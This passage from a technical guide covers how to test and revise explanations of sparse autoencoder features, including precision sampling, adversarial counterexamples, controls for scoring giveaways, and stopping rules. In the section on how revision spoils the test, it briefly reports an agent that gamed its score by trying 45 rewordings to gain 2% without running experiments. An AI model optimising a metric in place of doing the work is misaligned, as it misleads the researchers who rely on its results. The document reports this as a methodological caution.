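Weighting makes the estimate valid for one corpus only. Suppose the "days of the week" feature is active on 90% of the weekdays in timetables and 5% of those in stories. If timetables supply 80% of the covered contexts in a corpus, precision is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73 .$$

If they supply 10%, it is 0.135. A tester should therefore sample the kind of text on which people will use the explanation, such as user conversations if the explanation labels a feature in a monitor. Reporting precision separately for each kind of text lets readers recalculate overall precision for their own mixture.

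Machine-written texts don't belong to any such mixture. "Shrove Tuesday is a day for pancakes" is a counterexample to "days of the week" for this feature, but it has no sampling weight because nobody drew it from a population of texts. In principle, its weight would be its probability in ordinary text divided by the probability that the writer would produce it. Both probabilities are hard to estimate for a whole sentence, and a few texts with very large weights would probably dominate the result.

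Written texts can still guide the sampling. If the writer finds that the feature does not activate on weekdays in accounts of past events, the tester can search the corpus for such passages and sample them as a separate stratum to estimate how common the failure is.

When Oikarinen and colleagues compared metrics, they suggested combining precision on generated texts with recall on existing ones, as in Huang and colleagues' audit of neurons. The resulting F1 can be used to compare explanations tested with the same procedure, but it isn't the F1 on either set of texts.

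### Comparing two explanations

Two explanations of a feature should be tested on the same contexts, because separate samples would add random differences to the comparison. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, show how to do this for search systems. They estimate the difference between two systems from one weighted sample, which favors documents the systems rank differently because a document at the same rank in both contributes nothing to the difference. Their sampling methods generally cut the number of judgments at least in half compared with earlier methods.

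When a tester compares the numbers of counterexamples to two explanations, the contexts that both explanations cover cancel out. They don't cancel completely when the tester compares precision, because the explanations cover different numbers of contexts. The sample should therefore favour contexts that only one explanation covers, but still include some that both cover.

Suppose a competing explanation is strictly narrower than the one in the worked example. Judges then need to reread only the 181 sampled contexts that the original explanation covers. They find that the competitor covers 80 of the 90 active contexts, 48 of the 64 inactive ones from the top stratum, and 3 of the 27 inactive ones from the middle stratum.

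| | Original explanation | Narrower explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Covered and active contexts | 1,440 | 1,280 |
| Counterexamples | 4,915 | 955 |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The narrower explanation excludes a ninth of the correctly covered contexts and four fifths of the counterexamples. The comparison is fair only if both explanations were written without knowledge of these contexts.

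Comparing the adversarial success rates of two explanations requires a separate search for each, because a text that refutes one may not match the other's description. Both searches should use the same writing model, instructions and number of texts, and neither should have access to the record of the other. The tester should also repeat each search several times, because even with independent texts, a difference such as 20 counterexamples in 50 texts for one explanation and 14 in 50 for the other could easily arise by chance. Texts from one search are usually less informative than independent texts, because the writer builds on its earlier successes.

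Comparing many explanations at once also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Otero and colleagues note that comparing four systems with each other takes six tests, which have a 26% chance of producing at least one false difference if each has a 5% error rate. They use a test that corrects for this. They also found that the judging methods that best preserve the ranking of systems don't always best preserve which differences are statistically significant. A small sample may therefore put two explanations in the right order without giving good grounds for preferring one.

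### What to report

A report should give three numbers, each with the details a reader needs to interpret it.

| Number | Question it answers | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on natural text | When the explanation covers an ordinary context, how often is the feature active? | Corpus, context length, judgments per stratum, interval, and the rule-of-three limit for any stratum without covered contexts |
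| Adversarial success rate | How easily can this adversary find counterexamples? | Writing model, instructions, number of texts and searches, judging rule, and number of disputed texts |
| Recall | How much of the feature's activity does the explanation cover? | Activation threshold, and how the tester sampled the active contexts |

In the worked example, the report would give the original explanation's precision as "0.23 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.28) on one million contexts, from 1,000 judgments; possibly as low as 0.12 if the bottom stratum contains covered contexts that the sample missed." It would give recall as "0.90, from 100 of 1,600 active contexts." If an adversary had also written 50 texts and found 20 counterexamples, the report would list that result as "20 of 50" and leave it out of the precision estimate.

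## Checking that the test measures the explanation

An adversarial success rate or a precision estimate can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The active and inactive texts may differ in length or style, the judge may accept too much, or the adversary may be too weak to find counterexamples that exist. Testers can detect these faults by trying to score the test items without the explanation and by running the test on explanations of known quality.

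### Scores that don't need the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, by Xupeng Chen, takes the first approach. Chen wrote rules that use only information about how software assembled the scoring items, such as which token positions carry marks, without access to the explanation or the text. One of the four public pipelines tested was Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing, the scoring method with marked tokens. On stored runs for 500 random features of a GPT-2 SAE, a rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same runs.

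The giveaway comes from the way the software places the marks:

1. In an active excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum.
2. It then counts all the active tokens in the active excerpts, including the weak ones, and rounds the average up.
3. It marks that many tokens in every inactive excerpt.

Because the second step includes weak activations, inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9. All the inactive excerpts in a run have the same number of marks, so a rule that labels every excerpt with that number "inactive" is almost always right. In one run, every active excerpt had one mark and every inactive excerpt had two, so the rule labeled all 25 correctly.

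The counting rule needs the number in advance, and a language model doesn't. Chen therefore tried a rule that takes a whole run and labels the excerpts with the most marks "inactive". On 500 further features, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small sample from Gemma 2 2B, its lead was within the margin of error.

The position of the marks also reveals which excerpts are active. Neuronpedia cuts most of these active excerpts so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. In inactive excerpts, it places the marks using the same random seed every time, and that seed almost never marks the middle token. A rule that checks only whether the middle token is marked scored 0.979. EleutherAI's Delphi no longer centres its excerpts by default, but it always marks one fixed position in the inactive ones, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978.

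### What a score has to beat

Chen proposes reporting the best explanation-free rule beside every score. Let $f$ be the scorer, $e$ the explanation, $\tilde e$ a shuffled explanation, meaning one that belongs to another feature, and $G$ a set of explanation-free rules chosen in advance. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if

$$\text{score}(f; e) > B \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(f; \tilde e) \le B, \qquad \text{where } B = \max_{g \in G} \text{score}(g).$$

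Neuronpedia's stored scores fail the first condition, but this doesn't mean that the language models counted marks. When Chen gave the inactive excerpts the same mark patterns as the active ones, the counting rule fell to chance, while Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. The evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. It accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark, perhaps because it used the marks' position or because those excerpts were harder to judge.

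A score of 0.84 on these items therefore can't show by itself that the scorer used the explanation, but published rankings of features or SAEs may still be right. Chen compared rankings of 49 features on the stored excerpts and on new text cut at random positions. The rank correlation was 0.73, and a test planned in advance found no evidence that the position cue had distorted the ranking. The test also found no evidence of distortion in 200 trials with a cue planted on half the features. But the planted cue had barely changed the ranking, so we don't know whether the test would detect a real distortion.

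A scorer can meet the standard on cleaner items. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, predicted activations on the new text with a correlation of 0.33 when given the real explanation and 0.01 when given a shuffled one. Rules based on position alone had correlations close to zero.

### Matching counterexamples to activating texts

Adversarial sets can contain a stronger giveaway. If the counterexamples are machine-written and the activating texts come from a corpus, a scorer can separate them by style alone, which can hide the errors the tester wants to expose. Suppose a feature activates on a timetable entry but not on "She was born on a Thursday", and its explanation is "days of the week". A scorer that follows the explanation should accept both texts and so get the second one wrong. A scorer that rejects anything polished gets both right, and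 the over-broad explanation receives a high score.

Chen derives a limit on what a rule can gain from any one property of the items. If a share $p_+(s)$ of the active items and a share $p_-(s)$ of the inactive items have the value $s$, the best balanced accuracy from that property alone is

$$\frac{1 + D}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_s |p_+(s) - p_-(s)| .$$

When every active text comes from a corpus and every inactive one from a language model, $D$ is 1 and every answer can be determined from the source alone. If 70% of the active texts and 30% of the inactive ones come from the corpus, $D$ is 0.4 and the limit is 0.7. With equal shares, the limit is 0.5, which is chance.

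To match the sources, the tester needs written texts that activate the feature and corpus texts that don't. The writing loop's failed attempts already provide the written texts, and a corpus search finds the others. Alternatively, the tester can have one language model paraphrase all the texts and then measure the activations again, since some paraphrases will switch the feature on or off.

The active and inactive texts also need to match in length. Chen varied length and centring separately for 43 features. Jev's average score was 0.084 higher on 17-token excerpts than on 64-token ones, while centring changed it by less than 0.01. The tester can pair each inactive text with an active one of nearly the same length.

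Cropping is easy to overlook. Corpus contexts often begin and end mid-sentence, while a text written for the test usually starts with a capital letter and ends with a full stop. Cutting both at random positions removes this difference, as long as the tester then checks where the important words fall. Chen discarded a first set of windows because the strongest activations were clustered near the ends. Joining several excerpts into a longer passage doesn't solve the problem either. The activations peaked in the middle of each excerpt, and a rule that used the positions of the joins did as well as Jev.

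The tester must also run every text through the model in the same way. Inputs to many models should begin with a special marker. When Chen left the marker out for GPT-2, the median correlation between the new activations and the stored ones was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was present. Such an error could make a correct explanation look completely wrong.

After matching, the tester should check for remaining differences with a classifier that is given the texts but not the explanation. Rules that check only marks and positions can't detect differences in style. The tester should train the classifier on other features' test sets, because training on the same feature could teach it what activates that feature. Chen trained a small model to predict activations in Neuronpedia's excerpts, and on new features it did 83% as well without explanations as with them.

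A matched set works for testing a scorer or a judge, but not for estimating precision, because matching changes how often each kind of text occurs.

### Explanations with a known answer

Controls can also test the judge and the adversary. The table lists Chen's two conditions, adapted to a search for counterexamples, and adds explanations that the tester knows to be wrong or right.

| Control | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
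|---|---|---|
| The judge reads the candidates with another feature's explanation | Almost no text counts as covered | The judge is too lenient or responds to style |
| The adversary attacks another feature's explanation | Almost every covered text leaves the feature inactive | The activations are wrong, or the two features are related |
| A classifier separates active from inactive texts without the explanation | Close to chance | Source, length or cropping gives the answer away |
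| The adversary attacks an explanation that is too broad | It finds counterexamples | The adversary is too weak, so finding none means little |
| The adversary attacks an explanation that is right | It finds no counterexamples | The judge accepts texts that the explanation doesn't cover, or the activations are wrong |

The last two controls need features with known descriptions. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions built for this kind of purpose. Some are short programs that transform numbers or strings. In others, a language model follows a hidden instruction, such as rating how closely a word relates to road transport. Some functions have a planted exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

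The road transport function can supply both controls. The explanation "transport" is too broad, and an adversary should soon find that the function returns almost zero for "boat" and "airplane". The explanation "road transport" is correct by design, but the function returns only 0.41 for "bicycle", so an adversary using a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly count it as a counterexample. This second control measures how often the test rejects a correct explanation. If an adversary counts 5 of 50 texts as counterexamples to correct explanations, and 20 of 50 as counterexamples to the explanation under test, about a quarter of those 20 may be errors.

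The benchmark also shows how a weak adversary fails. Schwettmann and colleagues had language models choose inputs, observe the outputs and describe each function. The best model, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately and often missed small exceptions. The models tended to start with simple words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal little about a specialised function. Starting GPT-4 with some example inputs raised its success on functions about concepts from 56% to 89%, which supports showing the adversary some activating texts. Current models are much stronger, so a tester would have to measure their failure rate again.

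Most of these functions take single words, numbers or short strings, while an explanation of a feature applies to longer text. A closer control would be a small program that stands in for the feature. For instance, it could be active only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is then correct by definition, and "'stop' after a negative contraction" is too broad. The same writer and judge can test both explanations, with the program supplying the activations.

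Varying the size of the exception shows how small an exception the adversary can detect. An adversary that writes 50 texts spread evenly over everything the explanation covers has a 99% chance of hitting an exception that makes up a tenth of the cases, but only a 39% chance if the exception makes up a hundredth. Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics in a similar way with their Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests.

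Real features are less reliable as correct examples. Even for initial letters, Zhang and colleagues found only a few features that matched closely, mainly for B, H, F, G and A. They recommend scoring such explanations on the model's whole vocabulary, because scores on a held-out sample can hide a mismatch.

Even widely used benchmarks can fail a test with a known answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs. For one check, Chanin made artificial activations from known features and built a perfect SAE directly from those features. One evaluation, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier, ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin couldn't run this check on explanation scores, because artificial activations come with no text to explain.

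### Features with random parts

Several studies randomize the SAE or the model, instead of the explanation, as a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Fuzzing scores were often similar for the two, especially in larger models. In another control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Fuzzing scores were then near chance, so the test could detect the absence of any pattern.

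The features of the random models were simpler and tended to activate on one or a few particular tokens. An explanation such as "the word 'stop'" could be correct for such a feature. High precision therefore shows that an explanation predicts activations well, but not that the model has learned anything interesting. An SAE with many single-word features could also have more precise explanations than one with more abstract features. Testers who compare SAEs by precision should compare features of similar complexity, which they could measure by counting how many different tokens activate each feature.

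In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. The explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This limit still leaves room to learn, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the starting direction. A stricter version froze the random weights that determine which texts activate each feature, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

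Korznikov and colleagues used only random inactive texts, 50 for each explanation, so both sets of scores may fail to reflect differences in precision. An adversarial test of the same features could show whether the explanations of the restricted SAE are as precise as those of the trained one.

### Repeating the test

Chanin also measured how much the benchmark scores change when nothing but the random seed does. Over five runs on one SAE, the average explanation score was 0.839 with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is then

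$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\, s = 0.016 ,$$

where 2.78 is the usual statistical factor for five runs and a 95% confidence level. This looks reassuring, but a repeatable score can still fail to tell SAEs apart. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed in one setting, only seven of 34 metrics separated them better than chance, and the explanation score wasn't among the seven.

Scores for individual features are also far less stable than the average score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* drew new example texts from the same corpus and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. The share was 18% for detection in one model and 7% in another, and practically zero for simulation. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the next about as much as random picks would.

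Rewording the explanation is another control, since a sound test should give nearly the same result for two sentences with the same meaning. Detection did well on this check, with shares of 82% and 93%, while fuzzing did badly, with 24% and 27%.

A precision test usually concerns one explanation, so its errors can't be expected to average out over many features. The tester should repeat it with new samples and new searches, and at least once with a reworded explanation. If five repetitions have a standard deviation of 0.05, two single results must differ by about 0.20, by the formula above, before one explanation is clearly better.

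### Scoring the feature without an explanation

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue for evaluating SAEs without generating explanations. Generating an explanation involves choices about prompts and examples that affect the score, and a feature may follow a recognisable pattern that no short sentence captures. They call a feature interpretable if people can distinguish the texts that activate it from those that don't.

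In their main test, a person or language model sees four texts that activate a feature and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. People succeeded 64% of the time on 105 features, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The second method uses a small embedding model to check whether activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human results on the intruder test, compared with 0.48 for detection.

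In the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose also mark tokens. They mark random tokens in the intruder, as many as the activating texts have on average, rounded down. These marks should reveal less than Neuronpedia's do, but a tester could easily check this by running a rule that only counts marks.

Both methods can help find the cause of an explanation's low precision, but neither can measure the precision itself. If people reliably find the intruder, the feature follows a pattern and the explanation probably describes it badly. If they can't, there may be no sentence that describes the feature better.

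Testers could adapt the task by using a counterexample as the intruder. For the feature that activates on weekdays in schedules, they would mix "She was born on a Thursday" with four timetable entries of similar length and style. If someone who has never seen the explanation picks out the sentence about a birth, they have found a difference that testers could include in a revised explanation.

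## Rewriting the explanation and testing it again

A tester can use counterexamples to repair an explanation as well as to refute it. To repair it, the tester adds a condition that excludes texts on which the feature is inactive, ideally without excluding any that activate it. But a counterexample used to write the new explanation is poor evidence of how good it is, so every revision needs new tests.

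### Repairing an explanation

The repair takes four steps:

1. Group the counterexamples by what they share and the activating contexts lack.
2. Add the narrowest condition that excludes the group, meaning the one that removes as little else as possible.
3. Measure recall again on activating contexts from the whole activation range.
4. Estimate precision on contexts that played no part in the revision, then search for counterexamples to the new wording.

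In the first round of the invented search for counterexamples to "days of the week", every activating text contained a clock time and no counterexample did. Suppose the tester stops there and changes the explanation to "days of the week with a clock time". The table shows this revision and a second one, using an invented corpus where the feature is active on 1,000 contexts.

| Explanation | Covered and active | Counterexamples | Precision | Recall | Recall on the 200 strongest | Recall on the 500 weakest |
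|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 950 | 3,850 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Days of the week with a clock time | 620 | 280 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Days of the week in schedules and appointments | 900 | 150 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The first revision more than triples precision but loses about a third of the recall. The loss is mostly among weaker activations, such as "Bins go out on Mondays," so a tester who checked only the strongest activations, which are mostly timetable entries, would hardly notice it. The second round of the search also found counterexamples with clock times, so the condition excludes too much and still lets counterexamples through. The second revision therefore replaces the condition instead of adding another.

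When the missing condition is a nearby word, a program can search for it. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary into a very short text and measured a feature's activation. For one feature, no token had any effect on its own, but 39 did after "Despite", including "flawless" and "reassurance". An explanation that named only the words of approval would have been far too broad.

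### Training an explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* trains a language model to write explanations that produce activating texts. The explainer is a version of the model under study. It receives a feature's direction, inserted into its own activations, and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. The training then uses measured activations:

1. The explainer writes six candidate explanations for a feature.
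2. A second model writes four short texts for each candidate. The candidate's score is the highest activation on any of the four.
3. The program pairs the best candidate with a worse one, usually one that scored at least 15% lower. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second, a method called direct preference optimization.
4. The improved explainer writes new candidates, and the training runs once more.

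One explanation began as "HTML tags and their attributes", changed to the opening tag for a table footnote, and ended as the tags for superscript text. Every text written from the third version reached at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation, while none written from the first two did.

For the feature that Neuronpedia had described as web development instructions, the new explanation lists the programming language Dart, its core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, the "Zone" class, and the terms "async" and "Future". A text that mentions all of these activated the feature at 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. But because the text contains every item, the result can't show which ones are necessary for the activation. If the Flutter file is necessary, for example, "references to the Dart programming language" is still too broad an explanation.

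The main gain was on a measure close to precision. On 300 new features in each of six layers, 27% to 58% of the texts written from *SAEExplainer*'s explanations reached half the maximum activation. That was 3 to 9 percentage points more than for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best competitor. The texts were cooperative, so these shares may overstate precision.

The training reward is a looser measure of precision because it counts only the best of four texts, so an explanation can fail on three of them and still score well. It also doesn't penalize missed activations. When the explainer chose from ten candidates instead of two, more of the written texts activated the feature, but the explanations became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output. The paper suggests this probably happened because selecting for high activation narrows the meaning.

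A small human test gives more direct evidence about difficult inactive texts. Three people each read explanations of 50 features. For each explanation, they chose the better match from two similar texts, one that activated the feature and one with zero activation. They chose correctly 87% of the time with *SAEExplainer*'s explanations, 81% with Claude's and 62% with Neuronpedia's. Guessing would give 50%. However, the explanation may not have covered the inactive text, and choosing the better match is easier than judging each text alone.

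### Agents that test what they write

Other systems revise the explanation of one feature at a time. *SAGE* begins with the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and four possible explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text to test it, measures the feature's activation on that text, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or keeps it and tries another text.

*SAGE* tested its method on 120 features from three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share of texts written to fit the explanation that reached half the maximum activation was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's explanations and 0.59 for SAGE's. This share approximates precision, but only on texts of that kind. The simulation score rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. It is computed on examples with high, medium and low activation, which rarely include counterexamples, so it may miss much of the improvement.

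DAFI, an agent that Liu and colleagues built, tests an explanation by writing two sets of texts. The first set fits the explanation, and DAFI measures what fraction of these texts activate the feature, which is the explanation's precision on them. The second set is related but falls just outside the explanation, and DAFI measures what fraction of these texts leave the feature inactive. Any text in the second set that activates the feature is a missed activation.

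On 250 features, revision raised the first share from 87% to 94% and the second from 80% to 93%. On 100 of these features, DAFI reached 92% and 91%, compared with 85% and 73% for *SAGE*. In one case, the original explanation mixed the idea of adding with words about supplements. After five rounds, it covered only words for adding, such as "append" and "bolt on", and explicitly excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the explanations and ran the main evaluation, so an independent adversary might find more errors.

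Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a report on the forum LessWrong, describe an agent with a wider set of tests. The agent writes texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, matched pairs that differ in one element, and texts meant to disprove the current explanation. Its explanations had an average score of 81.6% on 27 features, slightly below the 83.8% for explanations that Delphi wrote in one attempt. The average combined detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, so precision could have improved without raising the average.

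Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that these scores penalise careful explanations. They asked interpretability researchers to write explanations with a clear scope, and these scored only 58% on detection. One researcher wrote that a feature activates on "so" or "thus" before "far" and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59%, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The longer description may have been harder for the scoring model to apply, but precision wasn't measured, so some of the researchers' explanations may also have been worse.

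Two other reported gains leave the same uncertainty. In 2023, OpenAI found that revising explanations using counterexamples raised its simulation scores, which depend mostly on recall. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, which also uses agents to refine explanations, reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy on features that are hard to explain.

### How revision spoils the test

An explanation can pass every known counterexample just by listing exceptions. The explanation "days of the week, except in births, weather, holiday names and complaints" excludes all six counterexamples from the two invented rounds. Suppose those topics account for a fifth of the 3,850 counterexamples in the corpus. Even if the exceptions cost no recall, precision rises only to

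$$\frac{950}{950 + 3{,}080} \approx 0.24 .$$

The next text about a trial that began on a Wednesday is a new counterexample.

Some of *SAGE*'s explanations list individual words, such as one that gives "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" as activating words and "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster" as exceptions. A list like this may be accurate for the words tested, but it gives a reader little help in predicting whether a similar word would activate the feature.

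Adding exceptions to an explanation can also make the next test easier. If a boundary text activates the feature, the explanation has missed an activation and probably needs to be broader. But DAFI's repair rules add exceptions when the score on boundary texts is low. A writer who reads that "extra" and "supplementary" don't count can use those words in the next boundary texts. The score then rises because the feature is already known to ignore them, even though the explanation still misses the original activation.

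Repeated testing inflates scores even when the wording hardly changes. Suppose an explanation has a precision of 70% on written texts, and a system tests it on five new texts per round until at least four of the five activate the feature. The chance of passing is 53% in one round and 95% within four rounds. DAFI keeps the best-scoring round and reports that round's scores, so some of its gain may come from luck.

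Parkhamchuk and Payne saw an agent optimise for the score directly, trying 45 rewordings in a row to gain 2% without running further experiments. A simple script that tried several writing strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the full agent.

### New tests for each revision

The tester should set some counterexamples aside before revising the explanation, preferably whole groups or all the counterexamples from one source. If a random split puts sentences about births in both halves, a revision that only adds an exception for births will pass the held-out half too. If the tester uses the held-out results to choose between revisions, that set becomes part of the revision process, and the final test needs another set.

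After each revision, the adversary should attack the new wording, because old counterexamples can only show whether the repair worked, not whether the new condition has weaknesses of its own. If the revised explanation is "days of the week with a clock time", the most useful texts combine clock times with past events or forecasts. An adversary attacking the original explanation had no special reason to write these.

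The final test should use a different language model as the adversary, and that model should not see the earlier searches. *SAGE* uses GPT-5 in every role, so a kind of text that GPT-5 seldom generates could be missing from both the revisions and the tests. Searching existing text adds test cases that don't depend on what a model generates.

A length limit, such as the 20 words that Dugan and colleagues allow, discourages lists of exceptions. The tester can also delete each condition in turn and measure precision and recall on held-out contexts. If deleting a condition changes neither, the tester should leave it out, even if it excludes several known counterexamples.

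Lamsiyah and colleagues classify an explanation as weakly supported if it is based only on selected activating examples. Correct predictions on unseen texts, including both those that activate the feature and those that don't, provide moderate support, and tests with hard negatives and counterexamples provide stronger support. A revised explanation that has passed only the counterexamples used to write it does not yet qualify for the moderate rating.

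### When to stop

The tester should choose the stopping rules before the first revision. Three are useful together:

- **Target reached.** The lower end of the interval for precision is above a chosen value, recall is high enough, and the final adversary's success rate is below a set limit.
- **No progress.** Two revisions in a row improve F1 on held-out contexts by less than the usual variation between repeated tests.
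- **Budget spent.** The search reaches a fixed number of rounds. *SAGE* allows three reviews and DAFI ten rounds, though only 8 of DAFI's 250 features reached the limit.

The tester should keep the version of the explanation with the best held-out results, which may not be the latest. In several of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent found a correct explanation partway through and then refined it into a worse one.

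Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every new text, and stopping as soon as it looks good, makes false success more likely. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes tests that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. These tests measure the effect of switching a feature off, but the same mathematics can apply to precision.

Suppose the tester wants evidence that precision is above 0.8. Starting from $E_0 = 1$, the tester draws covered contexts at random from the corpus and updates a running score:

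$$E_n = E_{n-1} \times \begin{cases} 0.95/0.80 \approx 1.19 & \text{if the feature is active} \\ 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 & \text{if the context is a counterexample.} \end{cases}$$

If precision is 0.8 or lower, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can check the score after every context and accept the explanation once it reaches 20. With no counterexamples, this takes 18 active contexts, and each counterexample cancels the gain from about eight active ones. To test four versions of an explanation, the tester should start a new score for each and raise the threshold to 80, which keeps the total chance of a false acceptance at or below 5%. The tester can't include an adversary's texts in the score because they aren't random draws.

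### When no short explanation works

For some features, every condition that excludes counterexamples also excludes many activating contexts. Such a feature may respond to several unrelated things, or it may have gaps that no general description captures. Suppose another feature is active on 1,000 contexts, of which 450 mention oven temperatures, 250 mention fever readings, and the rest have no obvious pattern.

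| Explanation | Covered and active | Counterexamples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperatures | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Oven temperatures or fever readings | 700 | 95 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Numbers with units | 970 | 47,530 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The second explanation is the best of the three, but it leaves 30% of the activating contexts unexplained. A vaguer phrase such as "temperatures in everyday life" might hide this gap, but it would also cover weather reports that don't activate the feature. The component-based format that Ma and colleagues use alongside their tree-based revision suits features like this one, because the tester can check each part separately.

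The tester should record:

- the most useful explanation, with its precision and recall for each part
- the share of activating contexts it misses, with examples from strong and weak activations
- any remaining groups of counterexamples, and any features that are active on them instead
- the length limit, the number of revisions and the adversaries used.

Someone building a monitor can then decide whether 70% recall is enough or whether to combine the feature with others. A catalogue with room for only one line should show "partly explained" beside the label.

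Parkhamchuk and Payne's results suggest that scattered features are harder to explain by any method. Each feature's best explanation scored 92% on average when the most common token supplied at least half of the feature's total activation, and 77% when it supplied less than a tenth. Each group had only five features, and these scores have the same weakness on precision as the earlier ones.

A verdict of "no short explanation found" partly reflects how far the search has gone. The agents in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* explained features that had first seemed opaque to the researchers, including one that activates on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. A later tester with a stronger model can start from the recorded failures and try again.
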